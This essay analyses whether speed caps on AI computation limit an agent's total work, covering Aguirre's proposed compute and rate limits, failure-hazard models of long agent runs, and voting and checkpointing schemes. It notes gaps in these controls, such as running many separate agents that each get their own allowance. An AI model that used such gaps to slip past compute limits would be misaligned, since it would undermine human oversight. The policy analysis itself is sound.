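# Whether Weak Long-Run Coherence and Memory Limit the Total Work of Speed-Capped AI Agents

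## Rate caps, total work and the question of coherence

A rate cap limits how much computation an AI system may perform per second. A government could impose one by law, or chip makers could build one into their hardware. The main aim is to prevent a runaway, in which AI systems improve faster than anyone can respond. But a rate cap does not limit how long a system runs, so a slow system can still do a great deal of work in total by running day and night for years.

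An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and seeing the results. It is coherent as long as it keeps the same goal, a correct picture of the state of the work and a workable plan. If agents lose coherence after a few weeks or months, a speed cap may indirectly limit their total work, because they could not make up for the slower pace by running longer.

### Two limits, one on speed and one on the total

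The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology), has proposed limits on both total computation and speed. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argued for a hard limit on the computation used to train a neural network and a cap on how fast the network then runs. The longer 2025 version, *Keep the Future Human*, gives the limits in its chapter *How to not build AGI* as 10^27 FLOP for the total compute behind any AI output and 10^20 FLOP/s for the rate. Both are starting values that regulators could adjust.

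FLOP stands for floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers at a given precision. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed. The rule has to specify the precision, because measured performance can vary by a factor of ten or more with the precision and the design of the computer. Aguirre suggests 16-bit numbers as the standard. By his rough conversion, 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the cap is roughly 100,000 chips.

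Whether that cap is slow depends heavily on the model. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed 560 trillion operations per token (a word or piece of a word), and that about seven tokens a second match the speed of human thought. That comes to a few times 10^15 FLOP/s, so a system at the cap could run some 25,000 such streams side by side. He thinks OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle of the ARC-AGI benchmark. A competent person solves these puzzles in 10 to 100 seconds, so he puts the rate for human speed near 10^20 FLOP/s, which means the cap allows only about one such system. An agent held to human working speed, the simplest case to reason about, is at the strict end of that range.

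Two of the hardware controls that Aguirre describes correspond to the two kinds of limit, on rate and on total work. A speed limit stops the hardware from running a model above a set rate, for instance by letting each chip connect only to chips on an approved list. Under metered inference, a "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, licenses a fixed amount of inference (running a trained model), measured in hours, FLOP or tokens. When the allowance runs out, the hardware stops running the model until it receives a new licence.

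The first is like the speed limiter on a lorry, which doesn't restrict how far the lorry can travel. The second is like a prepaid electricity meter, which lets a household draw power as fast as it likes until the credit runs out. Only the second limits total work, and only if the governor at some point refuses to renew the allowance. When allowances are small, it works mostly as an off switch.

Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He concedes that if the most capable systems followed the same path, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long". At that pace, a system running at an unchanged cap would do about 16 times as much work after three years. He therefore proposes an international agency with the power to lower the limit.

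More recent proposals would slow AI by other means. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that companies spend minimum shares of their compute on outside customers (perhaps 70%) and on openly published safety research (perhaps 25%). Its alternatives include a rule that only models at least nine months old may assist AI research, and a ceiling on assessed risk. None of these measures would slow a model already in service. The minimum for outside customers would, if anything, leave more hardware available for running agents.

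### What counts towards the total

A system running continuously at 10^20 FLOP/s performs 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Whether Aguirre's two numbers together limit total work as well as speed depends on what counts toward the total, and his text is inconsistent on this point.

In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre defines the "compute causal graph" of an AI output as all the digital computations whose results, had they been different, could have changed that output. "Output Compute" is the total compute in this graph. It includes the model's training, any earlier AI output that served as input, and the training behind that output, back to the point where a human "has provided a significant change to the input". The "Inference Compute Rate" is the compute used to produce the next output divided by the time between that output and the previous one. For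 a network that runs steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster.

Because an agent reads its own earlier outputs, these definitions count the compute used for those outputs towards each new one, so the total rises for as long as the agent works alone. At the maximum rate it reaches 10^27 FLOP in at most 116 days, and sooner once training is included. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would have 104 days. This would limit unsupervised work, but a person could bring the count back down towards the training total by making a significant change, a term Aguirre does not define.

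For slower systems the same total hardly matters. The times below follow from dividing 10^27 FLOP by the running speed, with training left out.

| Running speed | What it corresponds to, by Aguirre's estimates | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s | The proposed cap; o3 at human pace on ARC-AGI puzzles | 116 days |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | The proposed threshold for mandatory reporting | 32 years |
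| 10^16 FLOP/s | Upper estimate for a GPT-4-class model at human text speed | 3,200 years |

Elsewhere Aguirre applies the 10^27 FLOP figure to training alone, both in his example of how governments might introduce the scheme and in the highest tier of his safety standards, which prohibits models that exceed either 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in running. On this reading, which fits more of his text than the other, a finished model has no compute budget to use up, and the speed limit is the only limit on a working agent. That makes it harder to argue that the cap will contain total work.

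### Rate times time

An agent that works at a constant rate r for a time t does W = r × t work. A person in a full-time job works about 2,000 hours a year. An agent that works at human speed and never rests works 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours a year, or about 4.4 human work-years. Over ten years, that adds up to about 44 work-years.

Tightening the cap changes only r. At a tenth of human speed, the agent does 876 human-hours of work a year, less than half of what an employee does, but it can keep working. Operators can also run more agents. Aguirre counts tirelessness and easy copying among the structural advantages of AI over people. His rate limit applies to a system of connected networks and software, so connected agents would share one allowance. Separate agents would each have their own, and the limit does not restrict the number of separate systems.

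All of this assumes that the agent is as productive on its thousandth day as on its first. The way agents work gives some reason to doubt that.

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with a harness, which is software that sends the model a task description, carries out the action the model chooses, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Aguirre calls much the same thing "scaffolding". A step is one pass of this loop, made up of a model call and the action that follows.

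In each call, the model can use only a limited amount of text, called its context window, and it has no other memory of earlier steps. Information about the agent's progress is available only if the harness puts it into the window or the agent can look it up.

The record of a long run eventually outgrows the context window. The harness can then replace the older part with a summary (compaction), or the agent can keep notes and files outside the window and reread them when needed (persistent memory). Either method may lose information. A summary might omit the reason for an early decision, or a constraint the user mentioned once, and the agent then continues without it. The agent's goal may also drift so gradually that no one could identify a single step at which it changed.

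### The argument that coherence sets a ceiling

Someone who believes that a rate cap limits total work after all could argue like this:

1. Every agent loses coherence after some finite span.
2. When an agent loses coherence, its work stops or comes to nothing.
3. Nothing restores the lost coherence: not the agent itself, its harness, another agent or a person.
4. Therefore the total work of any agent is bounded, however long its operators leave it running.

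Nobody seems to have defended this argument in full. Aguirre does not rely on it, and his early predictions count against it. In a table of weaknesses in GPT-4-era models, he gave a 5% chance that scaling up existing methods alone would bring learning and memory to a high human level, a 75% chance that it would take scaling combined with other known techniques, and a 20% chance that it would take new techniques. For planning, he gave 30%, 65% and 5%. These were personal predictions, not the output of a model, but they show that he did not expect forgetfulness to limit agents for long.

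The closest published argument is an economic one about unreliable agents. As tasks get longer, the number of attempts an agent needs for each success rises faster than the length of the task. Cheaper computation helps little, because people have to check the results and their time becomes the larger cost. Long autonomous plans therefore stay out of reach for a while, which leaves more time for safety work. Under the same argument, that extra time disappears if agents become able to stay coherent by learning on the job, as people do.

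That supports something like the first premise, but it establishes only a price, which is weaker than a bound because an operator with enough money can try again. The argument also predicts that the price will fall as agents become more reliable, and it does not cover rate caps.

The first premise is ambiguous. An agent with a constant chance of failure per hour has a finite average span but no hour by which it must have failed, and models of how errors add up differ widely on how many runs last a long time. The second premise confuses the agent with its products. Code that passed its tests on day 10 still works on day 40, when the agent that wrote it has lost track of the task, although old work loses value unless someone maintains it.

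The third premise is the most important and looks the most vulnerable, since it has to hold for every harness that anyone might build. If a fresh agent can continue the work from a good set of notes, the first agent's loss of coherence causes little more than a delay. The argument for the ceiling fails if any one of the three premises is false.

Another gap is that the rate cap appears nowhere in the argument. If the three premises are true, they bound a fast agent's work just as they bound a slow one's, so the cap contributes nothing. The cap matters only if the span in the first premise is measured in calendar time.

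### Three clocks

There are three ways to measure an agent's progress: steps taken, human-equivalent hours (the time a skilled person would need for the same work), and wall-clock time, which includes time the agent spends waiting.

Suppose an agent takes 4,000 steps to do a job that would take a person 40 hours, and each step lasts ten seconds. The agent finishes in about 11 hours. Under a cap ten times tighter, it takes 111 hours, or nearly five days, but the job is still 4,000 steps long and equivalent to 40 hours of human work.

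Suppose the agent reliably loses coherence after 40,000 steps (the figures are invented for illustration). The faster version reaches that point in under five days and the slower one in 46. Both have done 400 human-equivalent hours of work by then, so the cap delays the work without reducing the total. If the agent instead loses coherence after 30 days, however many steps it has taken, the faster version completes about 2,600 human-equivalent hours and the slower one about 260, so the cap cuts the total by a factor of ten.

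Most failures caused by the model and its context window should follow the first pattern, because the model gets no new text to lose track of between calls. The second pattern requires something to go wrong while the agent waits or works slowly, such as a change in the outside world that makes its information about the work outdated. Real agents may well show both patterns.

The time horizon, the usual measure of what agents can do, is the length of task, in human-equivalent hours, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. An agent with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in one hour of running time. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer, rather than dropping to zero beyond ten hours. Because the horizon measures task length rather than running time, it does not show whether the same agent, run ten times slower, would fail at the same point in the work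 or sooner.

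## Models of how errors add up over a long task

Whether an agent can keep working for months depends on how its mistakes accumulate. The simplest assumption is that every step carries the same small risk, whatever came before it, and that a single mistake ruins the job. If each step succeeds with probability p, a job of n steps succeeds with probability

P = p^n

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at p = 0.99 the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. The 40-hour job in the earlier example took 4,000 steps, so an agent that gets 99% of its steps right has practically no chance of finishing it. The chance is 1.8% at 99.9% per step and 67% at 99.99%. To have an even chance, the agent must average no more than one fatal mistake in about 5,800 steps.

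Real agents break both assumptions. A programming agent that sees its tests fail can go back and fix the fault, so a mistake need not be fatal. Mistakes also depend on one another. A wrong belief at step 10 can spoil step 50, while an agent that understood the task correctly at the start may make few mistakes afterwards. Wang and colleagues therefore treat p^n as a baseline only, and give a more general product:

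S(n) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ)

S(n) is the chance that a run survives n steps. Each λ is a hazard rate, the chance that the run fails fatally at that step given that it has not failed yet. If all the hazards are equal, the product reduces to p^n. Modellers disagree mostly about whether the hazard stays level, falls or rises as the run continues.

Wang and colleagues use a small model, with illustrative rather than measured rates, to show how much recovery matters. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs an error, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of returning to clean at each step, about 60% survive. The average run lasts 53 steps without repair and 220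 with it.

No theory yet covers all the ways errors add up over a long task. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks in *The Horizon Gap* and concluded that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In some of the work they cover, runs tend to either go well or derail completely, and researchers cannot reliably predict which.

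### A half-life for agents

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard is constant per minute of human work. Under that assumption there is no need to count steps. The chance of success is

P(L) = 0.5^(L/T50)

where L is the length of the task in human-equivalent hours and T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T50 as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

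The total risk of failure is the same however the job is divided, so one 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute tasks. Ord explained this by describing a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole. He took this as a sign that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The data came from METR, a research non-profit. It had run AI agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and compared their success with the time people needed for the same tasks. METR's researchers had fitted a two-parameter log-logistic curve to the results. Ord drew his one-parameter curve over the results for six agents. It fitted some agents better than METR's curve and others worse, and about as well overall. He did not run a formal statistical test, which he listed as further work.

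If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes respectively, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough given the noise.

Human success rates did not fit the constant-hazard curve. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord says a constant hazard predicts 6.25% at 12 hours, but his own formula gives 0.4%, so the gap is wider than he states. He suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the human curve may combine people of different abilities.

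Ord measures the half-life in human-equivalent hours, so a cap that slows the agent tenfold changes neither the task length L nor the predicted chance of success. The average amount of work before a fatal failure is T50/ln 2, or 1.44 times the horizon, at any speed. An agent with a five-hour horizon therefore averages 7.2 human-equivalent hours of work before it fails.

In the web edition of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord adds that, for a survival curve of any shape, dividing the hazard by some factor at every moment multiplies every horizon by the same factor. METR had found that the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled about every seven months, which suggests that the hazard was halving at that pace as newer agents came out.

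### A failure rate that falls as the work goes on

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for modelling how long things last before they fail:

P(L) = exp(−(L/λ)^k)

Here λ, no longer a hazard rate, sets the scale of the curve, and k sets its shape. At k = 1 the hazard is constant and Ord's formula returns. Above 1 the hazard rises, as in a machine that wears out. Below 1 it falls, so a run that has survived its early stages becomes safer. The same formula in terms of the 50% horizon is

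P(L) = 0.5^((L/T50)^k)

so the only change from Ord's version is the exponent on the ratio of task length to horizon.

Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with about 0.37 for people. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives Hamilton's range for the most advanced models as 0.6 to 0.9. Each time the completed work grows tenfold, the hazard halves at k = 0.7 and falls by more than three quarters at the human value of 0.37.

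Ord conceded that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a second parameter always improves a fit, but k was also significantly below 1 for every model. He also noted that k had barely changed as models improved over the years. Progress had come from changes in λ, which lower the hazard at every point in a task by the same factor.

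Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon, which is what a human-like k would produce. He was puzzled that the fit instead gave it a k like that of other agents and a λ like that of people. He thought the cause might be noise, since there is little data on any one model.

A falling hazard has mixed effects on the agent's chance of success. With the 50% horizon held fixed, a lower k raises that chance on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones.

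### A 40-hour task for an agent with a five-hour horizon

Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours attempts a job that would take a person a 40-hour week. The task is eight times the horizon, so the constant-hazard formula gives a success chance of 0.5^8, or 0.4%. With k = 0.7, the exponent shrinks from 8 to 8^0.7 = 4.29, and the chance rises to 5.1%. Both results depend only on the ratio of task length to horizon, so an agent with a 50-hour horizon has the same chances on a 400-hour job.

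If attempts are independent and each has the same chance P of success, an operator needs 1/P attempts on average to get one. The last column below gives the average work before a fatal failure in an open-ended run.

| Shape k | Where the value comes from | Chance of finishing 40 hours | Expected attempts | Average work before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ord's constant hazard | 0.4% | 256 | 7.2 hours |
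| 0.9 | Top of the range for advanced models | 1.1% | 90 | 7.9 hours |
| 0.7 | Within that range | 5.1% | 20 | 10.7 hours |
| 0.6 | Typical for AI models, according to Ord | 8.9% | 11 | 13.9 hours |
| 0.37 | People | 22% | 4.5 | 56 hours |

All five rows have the same five-hour horizon. The average in the bottom row is much higher because a few runs last a very long time.

The total work in those attempts depends on how soon someone notices a failure. If nobody notices until the end of a run, 256 attempts of 40 hours take 10,240 human-equivalent hours for one success. If operators stop each run as soon as it fails, the total is about 1,840 hours. With k = 0.7, the two totals are about 780 and 190 hours.

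Current agents seem unlikely to detect their errors quickly without outside help. Wang and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. At the median, the error that caused the failure occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared another 67% of the run later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

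The early errors are consistent with a falling hazard but only weakly support it. The sample contained only failed runs, most of them short, and the annotator had to record the earliest fault that led to the failure.

Counting attempts as 1/P assumes that each attempt at a task is independent, which may not be true. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's newer set of 228 tasks. According to Zhao, they found that an agent's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected if runs were independent. Success seems to depend largely on the task, so retrying a task the agent has failed helps little.

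Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length can greatly change the average number of attempts needed. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of success on half of all 40-hour tasks and a 0.2% chance on the other half. Its average success rate is 5.1%, the same as in the table. But the easier tasks take 10 attempts on average and the harder ones 500, so the overall average is 255 attempts instead of 20.

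### Why a success curve can mislead about a single run

The fits of Ord and Hamilton use only whether each run succeeded and how long the task takes a person, not when in the run the agent went wrong. Reading the fitted curve as the history of a single run requires assuming that a ten-hour task behaves like the first ten hours of a longer one. This assumption can't be tested with METR's data, because each task has only one length.

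Ord had pointed out a related problem in a footnote to his 2025 essay. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the hazard on the combined curve will fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 2% per hour and half have 50%. The success rate is 79% on one-hour tasks, 41% on ten-hour tasks and 34% on 20-hour tasks. The apparent hazard falls from about 26% per hour to nearly 2%, because at longer lengths almost all the successes come from the easy group.

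Zhao proves a general version of this. Within a broad family of models in which tasks differ in difficulty, a log-logistic or Weibull success curve gives only a lower bound on k within a task. For example, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 is compatible with a within-task k of 0.6, 1 or 2, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. More data of the same kind would not show which of these is true.

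Repeated runs can help test whether the hazard within each task is constant. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both one-hour runs succeed should equal the chance that the two-hour run succeeds. If the hazard rises within tasks, the single task with the same chance of success is shorter than two hours, and if the hazard falls, it is longer.

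Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. In the newer data, the median model had a result of about 1.6 hours, pointing toward a rising hazard. None of the main analyses found statistically clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older data, the five most capable models all showed a rising hazard. The newer data are less clear. Three of five top models showed a rise when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, and none of ten models did when he kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

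These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. Zhao also offers another explanation for a k above 1, which is that a task's difficulty for an AI may grow faster than the time it takes a person. He worked alone and had AI assistants do much of the mathematics and write the code, so an independent replication would be useful. The analysis does establish that Hamilton's fits do not show that agents become more reliable as a run goes on, so Ord's 2026 concession was probably too quick.

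Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For 29% of the tasks, METR lacked usable timings and used an expert's estimate of the human time.

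A cleaner test is to lengthen the same task. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with five leading models of 2025, which had to replace each letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet, add long whole numbers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics, all without tools. Independent errors would make accuracy fall exponentially with length, but it fell faster on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high up to a point and then collapsed, at lengths between 7 and 344 items, far too short to fill a context window.

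Hou and colleagues model the collapse in accuracy as exp(−β₀Nα^(N−1)), where N is the number of items, β₀ is the basic error rate and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each added item. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.05, accuracy is 95% at 20 items, 58% at 50 and close to zero at 100, where a constant error rate of 0.001 would give 90%. Three other curves fitted about as well, so the acceleration in errors is better established than this particular formula.

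This is the best evidence here for a hazard that rises with the amount of work, but the set-up differs greatly from an agent's. Each model wrote its answers in a single reply without feedback, while an agent in a loop sees the results of its actions and has a chance to correct its mistakes.

The curves also disagree most where data are scarce. Hamilton found that METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, yet the Weibull's 99% horizon is only one twentieth as long. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull as more plausible before seeing the data, but considers horizons at that level of reliability deeply uncertain. The disagreement affects long projects too, because operators can split them into short pieces, and the agent's reliability on those pieces then matters most.

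The models' predictions differ widely for long tasks. For a 400-hour task, about ten weeks of full-time work, and the same five-hour horizon, a constant hazard makes success practically impossible. The Weibull curve with k = 0.7 gives a 1 in 3 million chance of success, and a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 gives 1 in 81.

When a log-logistic success curve has a slope of 1 or less, the average amount of work before failure is infinite, because a few runs last so long. Zhao estimates a slope above 1 for only one of 20 models in the newer METR data, but for 15 of 32 in the older data. Success curves of this kind therefore cannot establish a ceiling on an agent's total work, although the infinite average should not be taken literally, since it depends on extending the curve far beyond any task in the data.

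### Adding the calendar

Nguyen and Fithian note that their analysis ignores how long AIs take to complete the tasks, and the formulas of Ord and Hamilton also leave this out. A rate cap changes that time, so the models need a term for it.

Let r be the agent's speed, in human-equivalent hours of work per wall-clock hour. Let h be the rate, per human-equivalent hour of work, of fatal failures that come from the work itself, such as a wrong decision. Let m be the rate, per wall-clock hour, of fatal failures that come with the passing of time, such as an expired password.

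An hour of work takes 1/r wall-clock hours, and during that time the agent faces a calendar risk of m/r. Its total hazard per hour of work is h + m/r. If both rates are constant, the average work before a fatal failure is the reciprocal:

E[work] = 1/(h + m/r)

The table uses h = 1/200 and m = 1/1,000, values chosen only for illustration. Its last two columns show what happens if one of the two kinds of failure is absent.

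| Speed r | Average work before failure | Wall-clock time that takes | Share of failures due to the calendar | Work if m = 0 | Work if h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 196 hours | 20 hours | 2% | 200 hours | 10,000 hours |
| 1 | 167 hours | 7 days | 17% | 200 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 0.1 | 67 hours | 28 days | 67% | 200 hours | 100 hours |

Slowing the agent a hundredfold, from ten times human speed to a tenth of it, cuts its work per attempt by a factor of about three. A rate cap reduces work per attempt only through m, so if m is zero, the agent does the same work but takes longer.

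The two kinds of failure are equally common at the speed r = m/h, which is 0.2 here. A cap well above that speed makes little difference to work per attempt, but at speeds well below it, work per attempt shrinks almost in proportion to speed. If h falls while m stays the same, m/h rises. With h = 1/2,000, it is twice human speed, and an agent working at human speed averages 667 hours per attempt instead of the 2,000 it would manage without calendar failures. So as agents get better at the work itself, a cap could limit each attempt more, unless developers also reduce m.

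Long tasks that an agent must finish in one go are much more sensitive to speed. With the original values, a 500-hour task takes about 13 attempts for an agent working at ten times human speed, 20 at human speed and 1,800 at a tenth of human speed. If operators notice each failure at once and restart from nothing, the first success comes after roughly 10 days, four months and 137 years, respectively. Without calendar failures, the slowest agent would need about two and a half years. Saving checked results along the way would shorten all of these waits, especially the longest.

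The data discussed so far do not determine the size of m. METR's estimates of failure per human hour already include any calendar failures that happened at the speed of the tests, and the success rates do not separate these from other failures.

The effect of a rate cap also depends on whether h, the risk per hour of work, rises or falls during a run. If h falls, as Hamilton's fits seemed to suggest, m/r stays the same, so in a long enough run most of the remaining risk comes from the passage of calendar time. If h rises, as in the tests by Hou and colleagues, the agent's own errors tend to end the run before calendar time has much effect, and a rate cap does little except delay the work.

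## Checkpoints, voting and restarts

The slowest agent in the last example needed 137 years for a 500-hour task because every failure sent it back to the start. Engineers avoid this in most long-running machines by repeating work and comparing the copies, or by saving good results so that a failure loses only the work since the last save. The theory of repeating and comparing goes back to the vacuum-tube computers of the early 1950s.

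### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), John von Neumann studied networks in which every part has the same small chance ε of giving a wrong output. Without precautions, errors can accumulate from layer to layer. If a part has three inputs, each wrong with probability up to η, its output can be wrong with probability up to ε + 3η.

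His remedy was to run three copies of a network and feed their results into a "majority organ", a part that outputs whatever at least two of its three inputs carry. If the copies fail independently, the output is wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. For small η it is much smaller than η, so the vote removes most of the copies' errors but adds the organ's own error rate, ε. When a vote follows every stage, the error rate settles near ε + 3ε². With parts that fail 1% of the time, it stays at about 1.03%, however many stages there are. With parts that fail more than one time in six, errors accumulate despite the vote, and after enough stages the output is no better than a coin toss.

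Von Neumann calculated that tripling the network at every stage would take about 2 × 10^76 parts for a calculation 160 stages deep. He therefore replaced each wire with a bundle of N wires and added "restoring" parts. When most wires in a bundle carry a signal, these parts make more of them carry it. He estimated that a 2,500-tube computer built from parts that fail 0.5% of the time could run eight hours between errors, or about 1.4 × 10^13 operations, if N were 14,000. He called this impractical, but reliability rises quickly with N. Raising N by a quarter makes the machine about 1,600 times more reliable.

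All of this depends on errors being independent. Von Neumann shuffled the wires in each bundle because a fault that returns to the part it came from can become permanent. Then, he wrote, "the machine remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them". An agent that rereads its own mistaken notes has much the same problem. Von Neumann also admitted that a constant ε was unrealistic, since a part's failure rate may depend on its inputs and its history.

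### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied the idea to language models. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had to give the whole list of moves in one reply. They could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed completely with more.

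Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, gives every move to a fresh model call. The call receives the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the new position, which the harness passes to the next call. Since no call sees the earlier history, the context window never fills. The harness repeats each call until one answer leads every other by k votes, then accepts that answer. (This k is unrelated to the Weibull shape.) It also discards replies that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because both tend to accompany confused reasoning. About 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

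The chance that the vote picks the right answer follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and otherwise goes to one particular wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with w wrong votes and w + k right ones. Its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The swapped sequence makes the wrong answer win, and its probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. The odds of a correct result are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, which as a probability is

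P = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99 each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds by 99.

| Required lead k | Errors per step after the vote | Average calls per step | Chance that a million steps are all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 2.0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

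The required lead k grows only logarithmically with the length of the job. At the same p, a job of a billion steps would need k = 5 for a 90% chance of an error-free run and k = 6 for a 99.9% chance.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A reasoning model, o3-mini, had the lowest error rate per step, but GPT-4.1 mini was much cheaper for the whole job. In their preliminary tests, adding disks left the error rate per step about the same. Splitting the work into fresh calls seems to prevent the collapse in accuracy that Hou and colleagues found in long single replies, at least on a puzzle like this one.

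The puzzle is a very favourable task. Each step has one right answer, short enough to compare exactly, and the whole state of the work fits in a list of 20 numbers on three pegs. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. In a smaller trial, agents had to decide how to split multiplications of five- and six-digit numbers, and they voted on the splits as well. They solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

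Real work often goes wrong at the stage the Hanoi test left out. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), human annotators marked the first mistake in failed runs of 20 to 200 steps by agents in software engineering, computer use and science. The paper reports that the mistakes that start a failure are mostly errors of reasoning and planning.

### When the voters share a mistake

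Voting helps only when the right answer is the most likely one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten lowers that to less than 2%.

*LEAD* (2026) reports that a larger voting budget did not help in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces must change places along a line. A few steps are much harder than the rest, and the models kept agreeing on the same wrong move there. Letting the model look several moves ahead worked better. MAKER came close to the same trouble at step 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting. In the sample replies, the wrong votes chose the same illegal move after misreading which disk was on top of a peg. They lost partly because they gave the resulting position in two different formats, which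 the harness counted as different answers.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes such agreement to shared training data, prompts that steer every agent the same way, and agents influencing one another. Its model adds a hidden bias that sometimes makes many agents give the same wrong answer at once. Such a bias sets a minimum error rate. If it decides the outcome at one step in a million, a million-step job succeeds at most 37% of the time, whatever the value of k. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using different models and rewording the question, either of which may lower this minimum.

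### Does splitting a plan make it less likely to succeed?

The economic argument that longer tasks require ever more attempts from unreliable agents also includes the claim that dividing a plan among several agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry the whole plan. If the risk of failure at each moment falls during a task, every handover replaces an agent that is past the riskiest stage with one that has yet to go through it.

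Its example is a 160-hour plan and agents with a 40-hour horizon. A single agent finishes the plan 16% of the time. If ten agents split the plan into 16-hour parts, each succeeds 69% of the time, but all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time. If the single agent tries the whole plan ten times, it has an 83% chance of at least one success.

That last figure depends on a check, because somebody has to recognise the attempt that worked. The single agent's work is therefore checked at the end, but the team's work is not checked between pieces. The table repeats the comparison for the previous section's 40-hour task and five-hour horizon, with a Weibull shape of 0.7. The third column assumes no checks. The last column assumes a perfect check after every piece, with the agent repeating a failed piece until it passes. Each attempt runs to its end.

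| Length of each piece | Number of pieces | Chance that all succeed, unchecked | Average hours of attempts, with checks and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1 | 5.1% | 780 |
| 20 hours | 2 | 2.6% | 250 |
| 10 hours | 4 | 1.1% | 123 |
| 5 hours | 8 | 0.4% | 80 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 0.01% | 50 |

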